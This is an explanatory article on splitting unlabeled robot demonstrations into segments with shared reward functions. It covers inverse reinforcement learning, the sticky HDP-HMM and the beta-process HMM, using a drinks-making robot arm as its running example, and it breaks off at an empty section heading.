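# Splitting demonstrations into segments with shared reward functions: beta-process and sticky HDP-HMM models

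## What does it mean to split demonstrations into shared rewards?

In robotics and machine learning, learning from demonstration means teaching a machine a task from recordings of someone performing it, rather than programming the task by hand. Each recording, called a demonstration, is a sequence of states, each paired with the action the demonstrator chose there. Most methods assume that the demonstrator pursues a single goal throughout. That is reasonable enough for short tasks, but a person who cooks or tidies a room pursues several goals in turn, and many of the same goals recur the next day in a different order.

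A family of statistical models, most of them published between 2009 and 2015, takes this into account. These models divide each unlabeled demonstration into segments, which are unbroken runs of time steps, and assign each segment to a skill. All the demonstrations share one library of skills, whose size is not fixed in advance. In the later models, each skill has its own reward function, a numerical score for states and actions that represents what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

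### A robot that makes drinks

A small robot experiment shows why someone would want to split demonstrations into shared rewards. In *Skill Discovery from Multiple Related Demonstrators*, Ranchod (2017) recorded a person using a keyboard to steer a robot arm and make three drinks. Coffee, sugar and cocoa stood in separate containers near a pot of water. Three of the eight demonstrations produced coffee with sugar, three produced hot chocolate (cocoa and sugar), and two produced a mocha (all three ingredients). Each state consists of eight numbers, which give the angles of the arm's seven joints and whether the hand is open or closed. There are sixteen actions, since the operator could turn any joint five degrees in either direction, open the hand, or close it.

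A person watching can easily see the structure. Ranchod labelled the recordings by hand with seven skills: move to the pot, move to the coffee, move to the sugar, move to the cocoa, pour, close the gripper, and open the gripper. Apart from the gripper skills, his labels for a mocha begin with coffee, pot, pour, pot, coffee, and the same pattern then follows for the cocoa and for the sugar. The second "pot" presumably brings the arm upright again. He used the labels only to display the results, and the algorithm worked from the joint angles and the keystrokes.

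### From actions back to rewards

The standard description of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that pays the agent a number at every step. The agent seeks to make the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that come late. For the drinks robot, one reward function might pay for each step at which the hand is close to the coffee. "Markov" refers to a restriction that causes trouble further on. What happens next depends only on the current state and action, so an agent with one fixed reward function loses nothing by choosing its action from the current state alone, whatever came before. A rule for choosing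 actions in this way is a policy.

People do not always pick the best action, and a model that gave every slip a probability of zero would have to reject almost any real recording. The usual remedy is a softmax policy. Let Q(s, a) be the long-run reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The softmax policy picks a with probability

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

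where β sets how closely the agent sticks to the better actions. Suppose two actions differ in long-run value by 2. With β at 0.5, the setting that Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) chose in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, the better action is about 2.7 times as likely as the worse one. With β at 5 it is about 22,000 times as likely, and with β at zero the agent chooses at random.

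Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works in the opposite direction, from observed behaviour to the reward function. In a common version the analyst writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as closeness to each container, and looks for the weights θ that make the recorded actions most probable, which means maximising

Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ).

Many reward functions fit any given behaviour. In the extreme case, which Ranchod gives, a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any demonstration. But under a softmax policy, the zero reward gives each of the robot's sixteen commands a probability of 1/16 at every step, which poorly predicts a demonstrator who keeps heading for the coffee. Maximising the likelihood therefore favours a reward under which the actions the demonstrator took look better than the ones they passed over.

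Babeş-Vroman and colleagues illustrate this on a five-by-five grid with some puddles. A single path takes a shortest route from the start to the goal and touches no puddles. Their method gives the goal the highest weight and puddles a lower weight than dry ground. Many shortest paths exist, so this one could have missed the puddles by luck, but it is more probable if the walker meant to avoid them.

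### Why one reward for the whole demonstration fails

Ordinary IRL can handle a demonstrator with several aims, as in the puddle example, where one reward function covers both reaching the goal and staying dry. But it has trouble when the demonstrator does different things in the same state.

The drinks robot has this problem when its arm is upright over the water in the pot and its hand is closed around a container. If the container is full, the next step is to tip it. If the operator has just poured, the next step is to carry the container back, in a direction that depends on which container it is. The eight numbers that make up the state are the same in all these cases, because none of them represents what the hand is holding or what has already gone into the pot.

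If each ingredient goes in once per drink, the eight demonstrations contain eighteen pourings: eight of sugar, five of coffee and five of cocoa. Each pouring puts the arm over the pot twice, once before tipping and once after. If those two poses count as one state, the operator passes through it 36 times. From there the operator tips 18 times, returns to the sugar's place eight times, and returns to the coffee's and the cocoa's places five times each. A policy that depends only on the state must use the same probabilities on all 36 visits, so at best it can match these frequencies of 50, 22, 14 and 14 per cent. A robot that followed it would tip empty containers half the time and would sometimes carry the sugar to where the coffee belongs.

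Tasks that begin and end in the same state pose a related difficulty. Michini and How (2012) remark in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the earlier IRL algorithms fail on such cyclic tasks without modification. Fetching a container and putting it back is nearly a cyclic task.

An engineer could remove the contradictions at the pot by adding two variables to the state, one for the container in the hand and one for the contents of the pot. Where the relevant facts are known and easy to measure, this may be better. But someone has to know in advance which facts the demonstrator was keeping track of, which is much of what the demonstrations were supposed to reveal. The result would also be a reward function for the whole task of making a mocha. Ranchod objects to such global rewards because they are hard to reuse. The part that concerns sugar is useful in all three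 drinks, but nothing separates it from the rest.

### Why sorting whole demonstrations fails too

A less drastic approach keeps one reward per demonstration but lets the reward differ between demonstrations. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues had in mind a driver who is trying to get to the store safely one day and rushing to a meeting on another. The analyst must choose the number of clusters. Their algorithm gives each cluster random reward weights, then alternates between two steps. It first computes the probability that each cluster produced each demonstration, by multiplying the softmax probabilities of the demonstration's actions and weighting the product by how common the cluster is. It then refits each cluster's reward by IRL, weighting each demonstration by its probability of belonging to that cluster.

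A year later, Choi and Kim's *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* removed that last requirement. In their model, a demonstration joins an existing cluster with a prior weight equal to the number of demonstrations already in it, or starts a new cluster with a fixed weight α, so the number of clusters can grow with the data. They tested it on a simulated three-lane highway with three kinds of driver. It found 3.1 or 3.3 clusters on average, depending on the prior over rewards, and its grouping had an F-score of 0.98 or 0.99, where 1 means full agreement with the true grouping. The older algorithm did worse even with the correct maximum of three clusters, finding 2.2 on average and scoring 0.80. With a maximum of six, it found 3.1 and scored 0.96. The amount of data also mattered. On a small grid world with only a few demonstrations for each reward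 function, neither clustering method did much better than running IRL on every demonstration separately.

Sorting whole demonstrations can work well when the reward function does not change within a trajectory, which is the main assumption of the approach and one that Choi and Kim state explicitly. Later work in this line makes the same assumption. For example, *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu, 2017) lets a demonstration belong to several clusters with different probabilities. Those probabilities express uncertainty about which single reward lay behind the whole demonstration, and do not divide it into parts.

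A perfect clustering of the drink demonstrations would return three groups, one per drink, and each group's reward would have the same contradiction over the pot. It would also waste data. All eight demonstrations show how to fetch sugar, but the clustering would split them into groups of three, three and two, and the learner would have to learn pouring separately for each group. It would have only two demonstrations for the mocha, although the other six contain every movement that a mocha needs.

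Someone could segment the recordings by hand, or ask the operator to perform each skill separately. Niekum, Osentoski and colleagues give several reasons against relying on either approach in *Learning and Generalization of Complex Tasks from Unstructured Demonstrations*. The natural way to show a task is to do it from start to finish. Good segmentation can also depend on the robot's joints and the skills it already has, which an ordinary user does not know. Finally, someone has to decide when two segments count as the same skill and how finely to divide the task, and keep those decisions consistent as the skill library grows.

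### The inference problem

The remaining task is to use the states and actions from several demonstrations to jointly infer where the demonstrator switched skills, which skill underlies each segment, how many skills there are, and the reward function for each skill.

The usual starting point is the hidden Markov model (HMM). It assumes that an unseen variable zₜ, in this case the current skill, changes from one time step to the next with fixed probabilities, and that each value of the variable generates data in its own way. A boundary is then just a time step at which z changes. In a plain HMM the observation at time t depends on zₜ and nothing else, which is too simple for this purpose, because what the operator does depends on the current skill and also on where the arm is. Using each skill's softmax policy to generate the actions takes care of this. Leaving out the physics of the arm,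 which is the same for every skill, the probability of a demonstration together with its labels becomes

∏ₜ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) · π(aₜ | sₜ; θ(zₜ)),

where θ(zₜ) stands for the reward weights of the skill in force at time t. Over the pot, "pour" and "return the sugar" can now recommend different actions in the same state without any contradiction.

With seven skills and 300 time steps, there are about 10²⁵³ possible labellings of a single demonstration. The problem is also circular, because finding a skill's reward requires knowing which segments belong to it, which in turn requires knowing the rewards.

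Two choices define every model in this family, one for each factor in the formula. The first is the prior over sequences of skills, which governs p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁). The second is how to define a skill. The formula uses a softmax policy, but other models use something else.

### What kind of thing is a skill?

The earliest of these models treat a skill as a pattern of motion. In 2009 Fox, Sudderth and colleagues, in *Sharing Features among Dynamical Systems with Beta Processes*, described several time series as switching among a common set of dynamical behaviours, and tried the method on motion-capture recordings of people. In a 2014 paper, Fox, Hughes and colleagues explained the appeal of a common set with an example. Once the model has found a jumping jack in one person's recording, it can use that behaviour to describe other people's. Niekum and colleagues brought the approach to robot learning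 in 2012. For each skill, they modelled the robot's next position as a linear function of its previous position, plus noise. This model needs neither a reward function nor a record of actions, but it may group reaching for the coffee and reaching for the sugar as one skill if the two movements are alike. Niekum and colleagues added a separate step that uses the segments' end points to infer which object each reach was aimed at.

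A skill can also be a target state. Michini and How divide the observations into groups and explain each group by a simple subgoal reward, given only for reaching a particular place. "Get to the pot" fits this description. Ranchod responds with the example of a walker who must reach a flag while avoiding a swamp in between, where a reward for reaching the flag does not by itself explain the detour. In the kitchen, carrying an open container to the pot without spilling is a similar requirement.

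The most general option is to give each skill a full reward function. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Switched Markov Decision Processes* (Surana and Srivastava, 2014) builds complex behaviour from transitions between simpler behaviours, each with its own MDP. *Nonparametric bayesian reward segmentation for skill discovery using inverse reinforcement learning* (Ranchod, Rosman and Konidaris, 2015) followed with the method known as NPBRS. The case for rewards rests on the view that a skill is defined by its objective. Ranchod observes that two catches of a ball may share hardly any movements, depending on how the ball flies and how firm the footing is, yet everyone calls both of them catching. He also cites evidence from developmental psychology that older children copy what a demonstrator was trying to achieve and may use quite different actions to do it. A robot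 with a different arm could also reuse the reward, but would have to work out its own movements. However, someone has to choose features that can express every skill in the recordings, and the computer has to solve an IRL problem repeatedly for every candidate skill.

### Why the prior matters

None of these kinds of skill would yield a sensible segmentation by itself. If a model may use any number of skills, it can give every time step its own skill, with a trivial reward that makes the recorded action the best one. Ranchod notes that this fits the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly but that we learn nothing from it. With too few skills, the contradictions over the pot return. Setting the number by hand is awkward because a person who does not know what the skills are will seldom know how many there are. Even so, Villecroze, Braviner and colleagues (2022) found in *Bayesian Nonparametrics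 for Offline Skill Discovery* that recent methods for extracting skills from expert recordings still required a fixed number.

The prior instead has to assign high probability to reusing a skill and to staying with the current one, and low probability to adding a new one. Surana and Srivastava used the sticky hierarchical Dirichlet process HMM, in which all demonstrations share a single set of transition probabilities. Ranchod and his co-authors used the beta-process HMM, which gives each demonstration its own subset of the library and its own transition probabilities. This difference could matter in the drinks example, since an operator making hot chocolate does not need the coffee.

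## How can demonstrations share skills when nobody knows how many there are?

An analyst could fit the model with five skills, then six, then seven, and keep the best, but Villecroze and colleagues consider that extra search a drawback. The two priors behind the reward-based models instead allow infinitely many skills, with probabilities arranged so that any finite set of recordings uses only a few.

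Both priors come from outside robotics. Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2011), in *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization*, tried to work out who spoke when in recordings of meetings without knowing how many people were present. Fox, Hughes and colleagues (2014), in *Joint modeling of multiple time series via the beta process*, presented the BP-HMM for recordings of people doing exercises. The speakers in the first paper and the exercises in the second correspond to skills in demonstrations.

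Some letters change meaning in these priors. Here πⱼ is the row of transition probabilities out of skill j, not a policy, so πⱼₖ is the probability that skill k comes next when the current skill is j. The symbols β and γ are also unrelated to the softmax policy and the discount.

### An endless supply of skills

The first prior begins with a stick of length 1. Break off a random fraction and call the piece β₁. Break off a random fraction of what is left, call that β₂, and carry on forever. In symbols,

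βₖ = vₖ(1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₖ₋₁), with each vₖ drawn from Beta(1, γ).

Beta(a, b) is a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1 with mean a/(a + b). For a given mean, it gets narrower as a + b grows. Each break removes a fraction of the remaining stick drawn from Beta(1, γ), which averages 1/(1 + γ). With γ = 1, the first three pieces average a half, a quarter and an eighth of the original stick, and about a thousandth remains on average after ten breaks. With γ = 3, the first three average 0.25, 0.19 and 0.14, and about 6 per cent remains after ten breaks. A larger γ therefore tends to give more skills a noticeable share.

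Each piece then gets its own skill, drawn at random from a distribution H over all possible skills. In a reward-based model, each skill is a set of reward weights θₖ. Together, the pieces and their skills form a probability distribution over a countable list of skills. The Dirichlet process, DP(γ, H), generates such distributions.

The recipe leads to reuse without any further assumption. Suppose we draw n skills from such a distribution and skill k comes up nₖ times. Averaged over all possible ways of breaking the stick, the next draw repeats skill k with probability nₖ/(n + γ) and produces a new skill with probability γ/(n + γ). With γ = 3, we expect about 14 different skills in 300 draws and about 21 in 3,000, so the number of skills keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Choi and Kim used the same rule to cluster whole demonstrations.

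### Why the transition rows need common weights

An HMM needs a separate row of transition probabilities for each current skill, because what follows "coffee" differs from what follows "pour". If each row came from its own Dirichlet process, no two rows could lead to the same skill, because independent draws from a continuous distribution such as H are never exactly equal. Pouring after coffee and pouring after sugar would be two different skills, and nothing learned about one would help with the other.

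The hierarchical Dirichlet process (HDP) solves this by breaking the stick once. It draws β and the list of skills a single time, and then draws every row from a second Dirichlet process centred on β:

πⱼ ~ DP(α, β).

Since β puts all its weight on a definite list of skills, each row can only redistribute weight among those skills. On average πⱼₖ equals βₖ, and α sets how close the rows are to that average. If a skill has βₖ = 0.2 and α = 5, its probability varies from row to row with a standard deviation of about 0.16, so it will have a high probability in some rows and a probability near zero in others. With α = 50 the standard deviation falls to about 0.06.

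The common weights still matter once there are data. If the demonstrator has made nⱼ transitions out of skill j, and nⱼₖ of them went to skill k, the expected probability of k becomes

(αβₖ + nⱼₖ)/(α + nⱼ).

With α = 5, βₖ = 0.2 and ten transitions out of skill j, the expected probability of moving from j to skill k is 11/15, or 0.73, if all ten went to k. If none did, the probability is still 1/15, or 0.07, because k is common elsewhere.

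Fox and colleagues tested whether a common β helps to recover the skills from data, using a simulated chain with one main state and eight side states. From the main state, the chain could go to any side state with equal probability, and from a side state it usually came back. (The drinks task is a little like this, with the pot in the middle.) They compared this model with one that had independent rows, each with its own prior favouring few destinations. The model with the common β consistently found fewer states and predicted new sequences better. They add that independent rows can do just as well when the data have no such common pattern, or when the observations alone make each state easy to recognise.

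### Making a skill last

The HDP on its own doesn't treat staying with a skill differently from moving to another one. If βⱼ = 0.2, skill j has an average probability of only 0.2 of continuing to the next time step. The data can correct this, but inference may also settle on a bad explanation.

Fox and colleagues show how this happens with discrete observations. They simulated five states, each of which lasted about 50 steps on average and emitted symbols from a vocabulary of 20. The plain HDP-HMM could replace one state that emits several symbols with several states that each emit mainly one, and switch rapidly among them. The model gives higher probability to transitions that have already occurred, which reinforced this pattern. Even after 30,000 iterations, these rapidly switching sequences were still plausible under the model, and it also predicted new sequences less well. The drinks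 robot's sixteen keyboard commands are also discrete, so there is a realistic risk of a segmentation with roughly one skill per command.

Their remedy is to add a weight κ to the current skill in each row:

πⱼ ~ DP(α + κ, (αβ + κδⱼ)/(α + κ)),

where δⱼ puts all its weight on skill j. The average transition probabilities become

E[πⱼₖ] = (αβₖ + κ)/(α + κ) if k = j, and αβₖ/(α + κ) otherwise.

Setting κ = 0 gives back the plain HDP-HMM. The version with a positive κ is the sticky HDP-HMM.

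With α = 5, κ = 45 and βⱼ = 0.2, the average probability of staying in skill j is (1 + 45)/50 = 0.92. A skill that continues with probability p at each step lasts 1/(1 − p) steps on average, so 0.92 suggests segments of 12.5 steps.

But that is too short, because 0.92 is only the average of the rows' staying probabilities, which come from Beta(46, 4). A row with a staying probability of 0.88 gives segments that average about 8 steps, and a row with 0.96 gives segments that average 25. The mean of these two lengths is nearly 17. Averaging 1/(1 − p) over the whole of Beta(a, b) gives (a + b − 1)/(b − 1), which is 49/3 here, or about 16.3 steps.

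The ratio κ/(α + κ) roughly determines how sticky the average row is, and α + κ determines how much the rows differ. The three settings below all use βⱼ = 0.2 and have the same average probability of staying, but they imply very different segments.

| α | κ | Average probability of staying | Average segment length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450 | 0.92 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 45 | 0.92 | 16.3 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.92 | infinite |

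In the last row, the prior gives so much weight to staying probabilities very close to 1 that segment length has no finite average. Real recordings end, so every segment is finite, but an analyst who chose α = 1 and κ = 9 expecting 12-step segments would have allowed for skills that hardly ever stop.

In practice, the analyst does not have to fix γ, α + κ or the ratio κ/(α + κ) by hand. Fox and colleagues put broad priors on the first two and a prior with a mean of about 0.91 on the ratio, then inferred all three from the data. To check that stickiness did not stop the model from detecting fast switching, they simulated four states that each continued with a probability of only 0.4. The model inferred a much lower ratio and found the states about as quickly as the plain HDP-HMM, though with more variation between runs.

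The same κ applies to every skill. That suited meetings, where the different speakers could be expected to talk for similar lengths of time, but the drinks robot needs a single command to close its gripper and many to carry a container to the pot. With the values of the example, the prior is worth 50 observed time steps. If the operator closes the gripper once for each of the eighteen pourings, and the skill lasts one step each time, the expected probability of staying falls from 0.92 only to 46/68, or 0.68. It would take many more drinks to learn how brief this skill is, unless the data also pulled κ down. (All these segment lengths follow a geometric distribution, whose realism for human demonstrators is a separate matter.)

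To run the model on a computer, Fox and colleagues also cut the infinite list off at L skills, with L = 20 in most of their simulations, and draw β from Dir(γ/L, …, γ/L). Dir is the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to several probabilities that add up to 1. Someone still has to guess an upper limit, but setting L too high mostly just adds computing time, because the prior gives the surplus skills little weight. An ordinary HMM with too many states has no such prior discouraging it from using them all.

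### A list of skills for each demonstration

The sticky HDP-HMM was designed for single recordings, so nothing in it distinguishes one demonstration from another. Using it on eight demonstrations means applying the same β and rows to all eight.

The BP-HMM adds a step that selects which skills are available in each demonstration before any switching takes place. Each skill k in the infinite library has a global probability ωₖ. For each demonstration i, the model includes each skill independently with probability ωₖ and records the results in a binary list fᵢ, where fᵢₖ = 1 means that skill k is available. A skill with ωₖ = 0.9 will be on about nine in ten lists, and one with ωₖ = 0.05 on about one in twenty.

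The beta process generates the skill probabilities ωₖ and has two parameters, a mass M and a concentration c. (Fox and colleagues call the mass α, but it is different from the α of the HDP.) With c = 1, the expected number of skills whose probability lies between a and b is M ln(b/a). If M = 3, about 2.1 skills are expected to have probabilities above 1/2, 4.8 between 1/10 and 1/2, and 6.9 between 1/100 and 1/10. Each further tenfold drop in probability adds another 6.9, so there are infinitely many skills. But the rare ones contribute so little that the probabilities sum to 3 on average, which is the expected number of skills on each list.

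It is possible to generate the lists one after another without ever computing the ωₖ. The rule for doing so, with c = 1, is the Indian buffet process, whose name comes from a story about customers choosing dishes from an endless buffet. The first demonstration takes a random number of skills from a Poisson distribution with mean M. For each later demonstration i,

1. include each skill k that has already appeared with probability mₖ/i, where mₖ is the number of earlier demonstrations that have it, and
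2. add a number of new skills drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean M/i.

With M = 3, eight demonstrations are expected to add 3, 1.5, 1, 0.75, 0.6, 0.5, 0.43 and 0.38 new skills in turn, for a total of about 8.2 distinct skills. Each demonstration still has 3 skills on average. A ninth would add an expected third of a skill, and a set of 124 demonstrations would have only about 16 distinct skills.

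The process also determines how widely skills are shared, because the expected number of skills on exactly m of the lists is M/m. Of the 8.2 expected skills, 3 appear in only one demonstration, 1.5 in exactly two, and about 0.4 in all eight.

The drink demonstrations share more skills than the buffet process predicts. By Ranchod's hand labels, each mocha uses all seven skills and each of the other drinks uses six, an average of 6.25. Five of the seven skills (pot, sugar, pour, and opening and closing the gripper) are in all eight demonstrations. If M is set to 6.25 to match the average, the expected number of distinct skills is 17, and the expected number common to all eight demonstrations is less than one. No value of M can match both the average and the total of seven, because with c = 1 and eight demonstrations the expected total is always 2.7 times the expected number of skills per demonstration.

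The second setting is what loosens this link. In general, the expected total after N demonstrations is

M × [1 + c/(c + 1) + c/(c + 2) + … + c/(c + N − 1)],

so a smaller c means more sharing. With c at about 0.05 and M at 6.25, the prior expects seven skills in eight demonstrations, as in the drinks. Fox and colleagues infer both M and c from the data. But Ranchod writes the model with c = 1, and so do Niekum, Chitta and colleagues, in *Incremental Semantically Grounded Learning from Demonstration*, who used it to segment demonstrations of furniture assembly. Clear data can overcome the prior. Where the data are ambiguous, though, fixing c at 1 favours inventing a skill for one demonstration more than closely related tasks would justify.

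### Switching within the list

Once a demonstration has its list, it gets its own transition rows:

πⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ ~ Dir([γ, …, γ + κ, …, γ] ⊗ fᵢ),

where the extra κ sits in position j. The symbol ⊗ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so the weight of every skill that is not on the list becomes zero. If coffee is off the list for a hot chocolate, no time step in that recording can belong to the coffee skill, however much the first few movements towards the cocoa may resemble a reach for the coffee. What remains is an ordinary HMM with a finite number of states. Unlike the blocked version of the sticky HDP-HMM, this needs no upper limit on the library.

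The γ in this formula is a prior weight given equally to each available skill, and is unrelated to the γ used in stick-breaking. With Kᵢ skills available, the average probability of staying is (γ + κ)/(Kᵢγ + κ). With γ = 1, κ = 45 and five skills, the probability of staying has the same Beta(46, 4) distribution as in the earlier example, and the average segment again lasts 16.3 steps. But the average length now depends on the number of available skills, falling to 10.2 steps with seven skills, as in a mocha, and rising to 47 with three. Under this prior, demonstrations with more skills switch more often, whether or not the demonstrator moves on sooner.

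A skill can be on a recording's list and never occur in that recording. Suppose seven of the eight lists are settled and five of them contain coffee. Before looking at the eighth recording, the Indian buffet process gives coffee a 5/8 probability of being on its list. If that recording is of hot chocolate being made, coffee has to be ruled out using the movements. They fit the coffee skill poorly, and every unused skill on a list takes some transition probability away from the skills that do occur.

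| | Sticky HDP-HMM, applied to all demonstrations | BP-HMM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the library | governed by γ, and tends to grow with the number of time steps | governed by M and c, and tends to grow with the number of demonstrations |
| Skills available to a demonstration | all of them | those on its list fᵢ |
| Transition rows | one set for all demonstrations | a new set for each demonstration |
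| Where the prior expects a switch to lead | to other skills in proportion to βₖ | to every other skill on the list equally |
| Stickiness | κ relative to α | κ relative to γ and the length of the list |

### The same skills in a different order

Suppose two people wipe down a kitchen in laps, one going from the sink to the stove to the table and the other going the opposite way. Both use the same three skills, so their skill lists in the BP-HMM are identical, and the priors differ only in whether the two people share transition rows.

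In this example, each person leaves each place three times, and both models give each of the two possible destinations a prior weight of 1. When the first person leaves the sink, they always go to the stove. With separate rows, the probability of three such moves is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, because each move to the stove raises the predicted probability of another. The second person always goes to the table, which also has a probability of 1/4, so the joint probability is 1/16. With a single row, the same six moves have a probability of 1/140, because each person's moves lower the predicted probability of the other's. Separate rows therefore make the observed moves 8.75 times as probable at the sink, and about 670 times as probable over all three places.

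If both people go round the same way, the single row does better instead. At the sink, the separate rows still give 1/16, while the single row gives 1/7, because the first person's move makes the same move by the second more probable. Over the three places, the single row does better by a factor of about 12. This advantage grows quickly with the number of people who go round the same way. With eight, separate rows mean learning the route eight times, and the single row does better by a factor of more than 2,600 at the sink alone.

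Pooling the transitions can also help estimate how long skills last. For the drinks robot, the single set of rows was estimated from eighteen closings of the gripper. In the BP-HMM, each demonstration has its own rows, and a mocha demonstration includes only three closings. With seven skills on its list, γ = 1 and κ = 45, those three closings lower the expected probability of staying in the skill only from 0.88 to 0.84, compared with 0.68 for the pooled rows.

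Both models can still find the right segments. The factor of 670 is spread over eighteen switches, or about 1.4 per switch. If the stove-wiping skill predicts a few actions at the stove twice as well as any other skill, that evidence easily outweighs the penalty for an unusual order. The choice of rows matters most when neighbouring skills lead to similar actions, because the model must then rely partly on the order of skills to place the boundary between them.

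### Does a single transition matrix discourage sharing?

Ranchod chose the BP-HMM for his NPBRS method because he considered the HDP-HMM unsuitable for demonstrations of different tasks. He objected that the HDP-HMM models every trajectory as having the same skills and the same transition dynamics.

The part about dynamics is right if a single set of rows covers all the demonstrations. The part about skills needs a qualification, because every skill is available to every demonstration but a demonstration does not have to use them all. Of the eighteen pourings in the drinks task, thirteen are of something other than coffee. If each ingredient were drawn independently with those frequencies, the probability that a drink with two ingredients has no coffee would be (13/18)², or 0.52. Hot chocolate is therefore not unusual under a single matrix. The assumption becomes a problem for longer demonstrations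 without coffee, because the probability of leaving it out in twenty such choices would be about 0.0015.

The HDP-HMM lets demonstrations share skills. All the rows of its transition matrix draw on one list, so a skill found in the first recording is available in the eighth. The single matrix does impose a common pattern of switching on all the demonstrations. The beta process, by contrast, in its usual form with c = 1, makes it likely that many skills will belong to only one demonstration.

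Fox and colleagues argue that sharing exactly the same states and transitions can hide behaviours unique to one recording and make predictions worse, citing simulations and their own motion-capture work. They compared models on six motion-capture recordings of two people, in which human annotators had identified twelve exercises. The beta-process model labelled the time steps more accurately than ordinary HMMs and Gaussian mixture models, however many states those models had. The other models also used almost every state in almost every recording, while the beta-process model inferred lists of behaviours closer to the annotators' lists.

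These results favour the beta-process model as a whole, but they do not isolate the effect of the lists. The models it was compared with had a fixed number of states and no stickiness, and Fox and colleagues fitted them by maximum likelihood. A sticky HDP-HMM with the same model of motion would have been a closer comparison. The lists also did not preserve every unique exercise. The beta-process model replaced side bends with twists even when the computation started from the annotators' labels, and restoring the missing exercises lowered the model's overall probability. The researchers attribute this to the model of motion rather than the prior.

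The two features that distinguish the BP-HMM, separate lists and separate rows, need not go together. A model could keep the common β and draw a new set of rows from it for each demonstration, so that all skills remain available but the switching patterns can differ. Fox and colleagues describe a roughly similar model by Saria, Koller and Penn (2010), in which every time series uses all of a fixed set of topics, but with its own frequencies and patterns over time. This compromise might be enough for the drinks, where the demonstrations share most of their skills.

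After eight demonstrations, the BP-HMM can predict which skills a ninth will use. With c = 1, for instance, a skill that was on all eight lists has a probability of 8/9. But the model can't use the earlier demonstrations to predict the order of the skills, because the ninth gets separate rows, drawn anew from the same symmetric prior. A robot needs an order to carry out the task, so after segmenting their furniture demonstrations, Niekum and colleagues built a separate transition graph, in which one type of movement can follow another if it did so in any demonstration. They then split some of the graph's nodes according to what had come before, and trained classifiers to choose the next movement from the positions of the robot and the objects.

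## What kind of reward can a skill have?

The priors in the previous section generate sequences of skills. To judge whether a sequence fits a recording, a model also needs the probability of what the demonstrator did under each skill. Niekum and colleagues used a linear rule of motion for this. Ranchod keeps their prior but replaces the rule with a decision-maker. Under skill z, an agent in state s chooses action a with probability

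P(a | s, z) = exp(τQ_z(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(τQ_z(s, a′)),

and the environment then produces the next state from its transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a). This is the softmax policy again, with τ in place of β. Each skill has its own reward function R_z and therefore its own values Q_z, while the states, the actions and T are the same for all skills.

### Why the dynamics cancel

Under skill z, the probability of one recorded step is

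P(aₜ | sₜ, z) · T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The second factor does not depend on z, so it cancels when the model compares two skills. Suppose the operator of the drinks robot presses a key to turn a joint and the joint sticks, which happens one time in a hundred. This makes the recording a hundred times less probable under every skill, so the accident doesn't favor any of them. Under a linear rule of motion, the same accident would look like an unusual movement, and a run of such accidents could look like a new skill.

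T cancels only if the actions were recorded. With only a video, the model would have to add up the probabilities of all the actions that could have led to each new position, and T would stay in the sum. The dynamics also have to be the same for every skill. If a full container makes the arm sag and the state does not include the load, the arm's movements provide information about the skill that this comparison leaves out.

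Even when T cancels from the comparison, the computer still needs it to work out the values:

Q_z(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [R_z(s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q_z(s′, a′)].

An error in T can therefore cause an error in the inferred reward. For example, a walker may keep well away from a swamp because the ground around it is slippery. If an analyst's T leaves out the slipping, the analyst may attribute the distance to a dislike of the dry ground near the swamp.

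### The switched MDP

In Surana and Srivastava's switched MDP, a hidden variable with a sticky HDP prior selects which reward function applies. In their abstract, they compare this with switched linear dynamical systems, in which the hidden variable selects a rule of motion.

The model was tested on a simulated surveillance scenario. A surveillance observer wants to predict where someone will go next and recognise what kind of behaviour it is, but doesn't need to reproduce it. According to the abstract, which gives no figures, the model was effective at learning, predicting and classifying complex behaviours. A model like this can classify a new track by comparing how probable the track is under versions of the model fitted to different kinds of behaviour.

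### A single target state

Nothing so far restricts the reward function R_z. The tightest restriction in this family is that of Michini and How, who give each skill a subgoal g and the reward

R_g(s) = c if s = g, and 0 otherwise,

with c a positive constant. They use a softmax policy, so an action is probable if it brings the agent closer to g.

They also cluster single time steps without a Markov chain over skills, using the rule Choi and Kim apply to whole demonstrations. A subgoal gains steps in proportion to the number it already has, whatever their order, so shuffling the recording would leave the inferred subgoals unchanged.

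This matters when an action fits two subgoals equally well. Suppose the steps just before and after it belong to subgoal A, but of all the other steps in the data, 40 belong to A and 60 to B. Ignoring new subgoals, the model assigns the ambiguous step to B with probability 0.6. In a Markov chain with two skills and a staying probability of 0.92, staying in A is (0.92/0.08)², or about 132, times as probable as switching to B and back. Strong enough evidence from the actions can still outweigh this preference for staying. If each action is six times as probable under B as under A, it takes three such actions in a row to make the switch more probable, since 6³ = 216 exceeds 132 and 6² = 36 does not.

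In Michini and How's own test, a simulated demonstrator visited three subgoals in turn on a 20-by-20 grid with walls, where each move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.7. After 100 iterations, the model had found all three subgoals but had not settled the labels of steps consistent with more than one. So the method is better at finding subgoals than at finding the exact boundaries between segments.

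Ignoring time does help on tasks that end where they began. In a second test, the demonstrator went round four subgoals and returned to the start. The model found all four, while three IRL methods with a single reward function never converged to a policy that matched the demonstrations. But a robot repeating the loop needs an order for the subgoals, which the model does not contain. Michini and How suggest using the order in which the demonstrator reached them.

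### A flag behind a swamp

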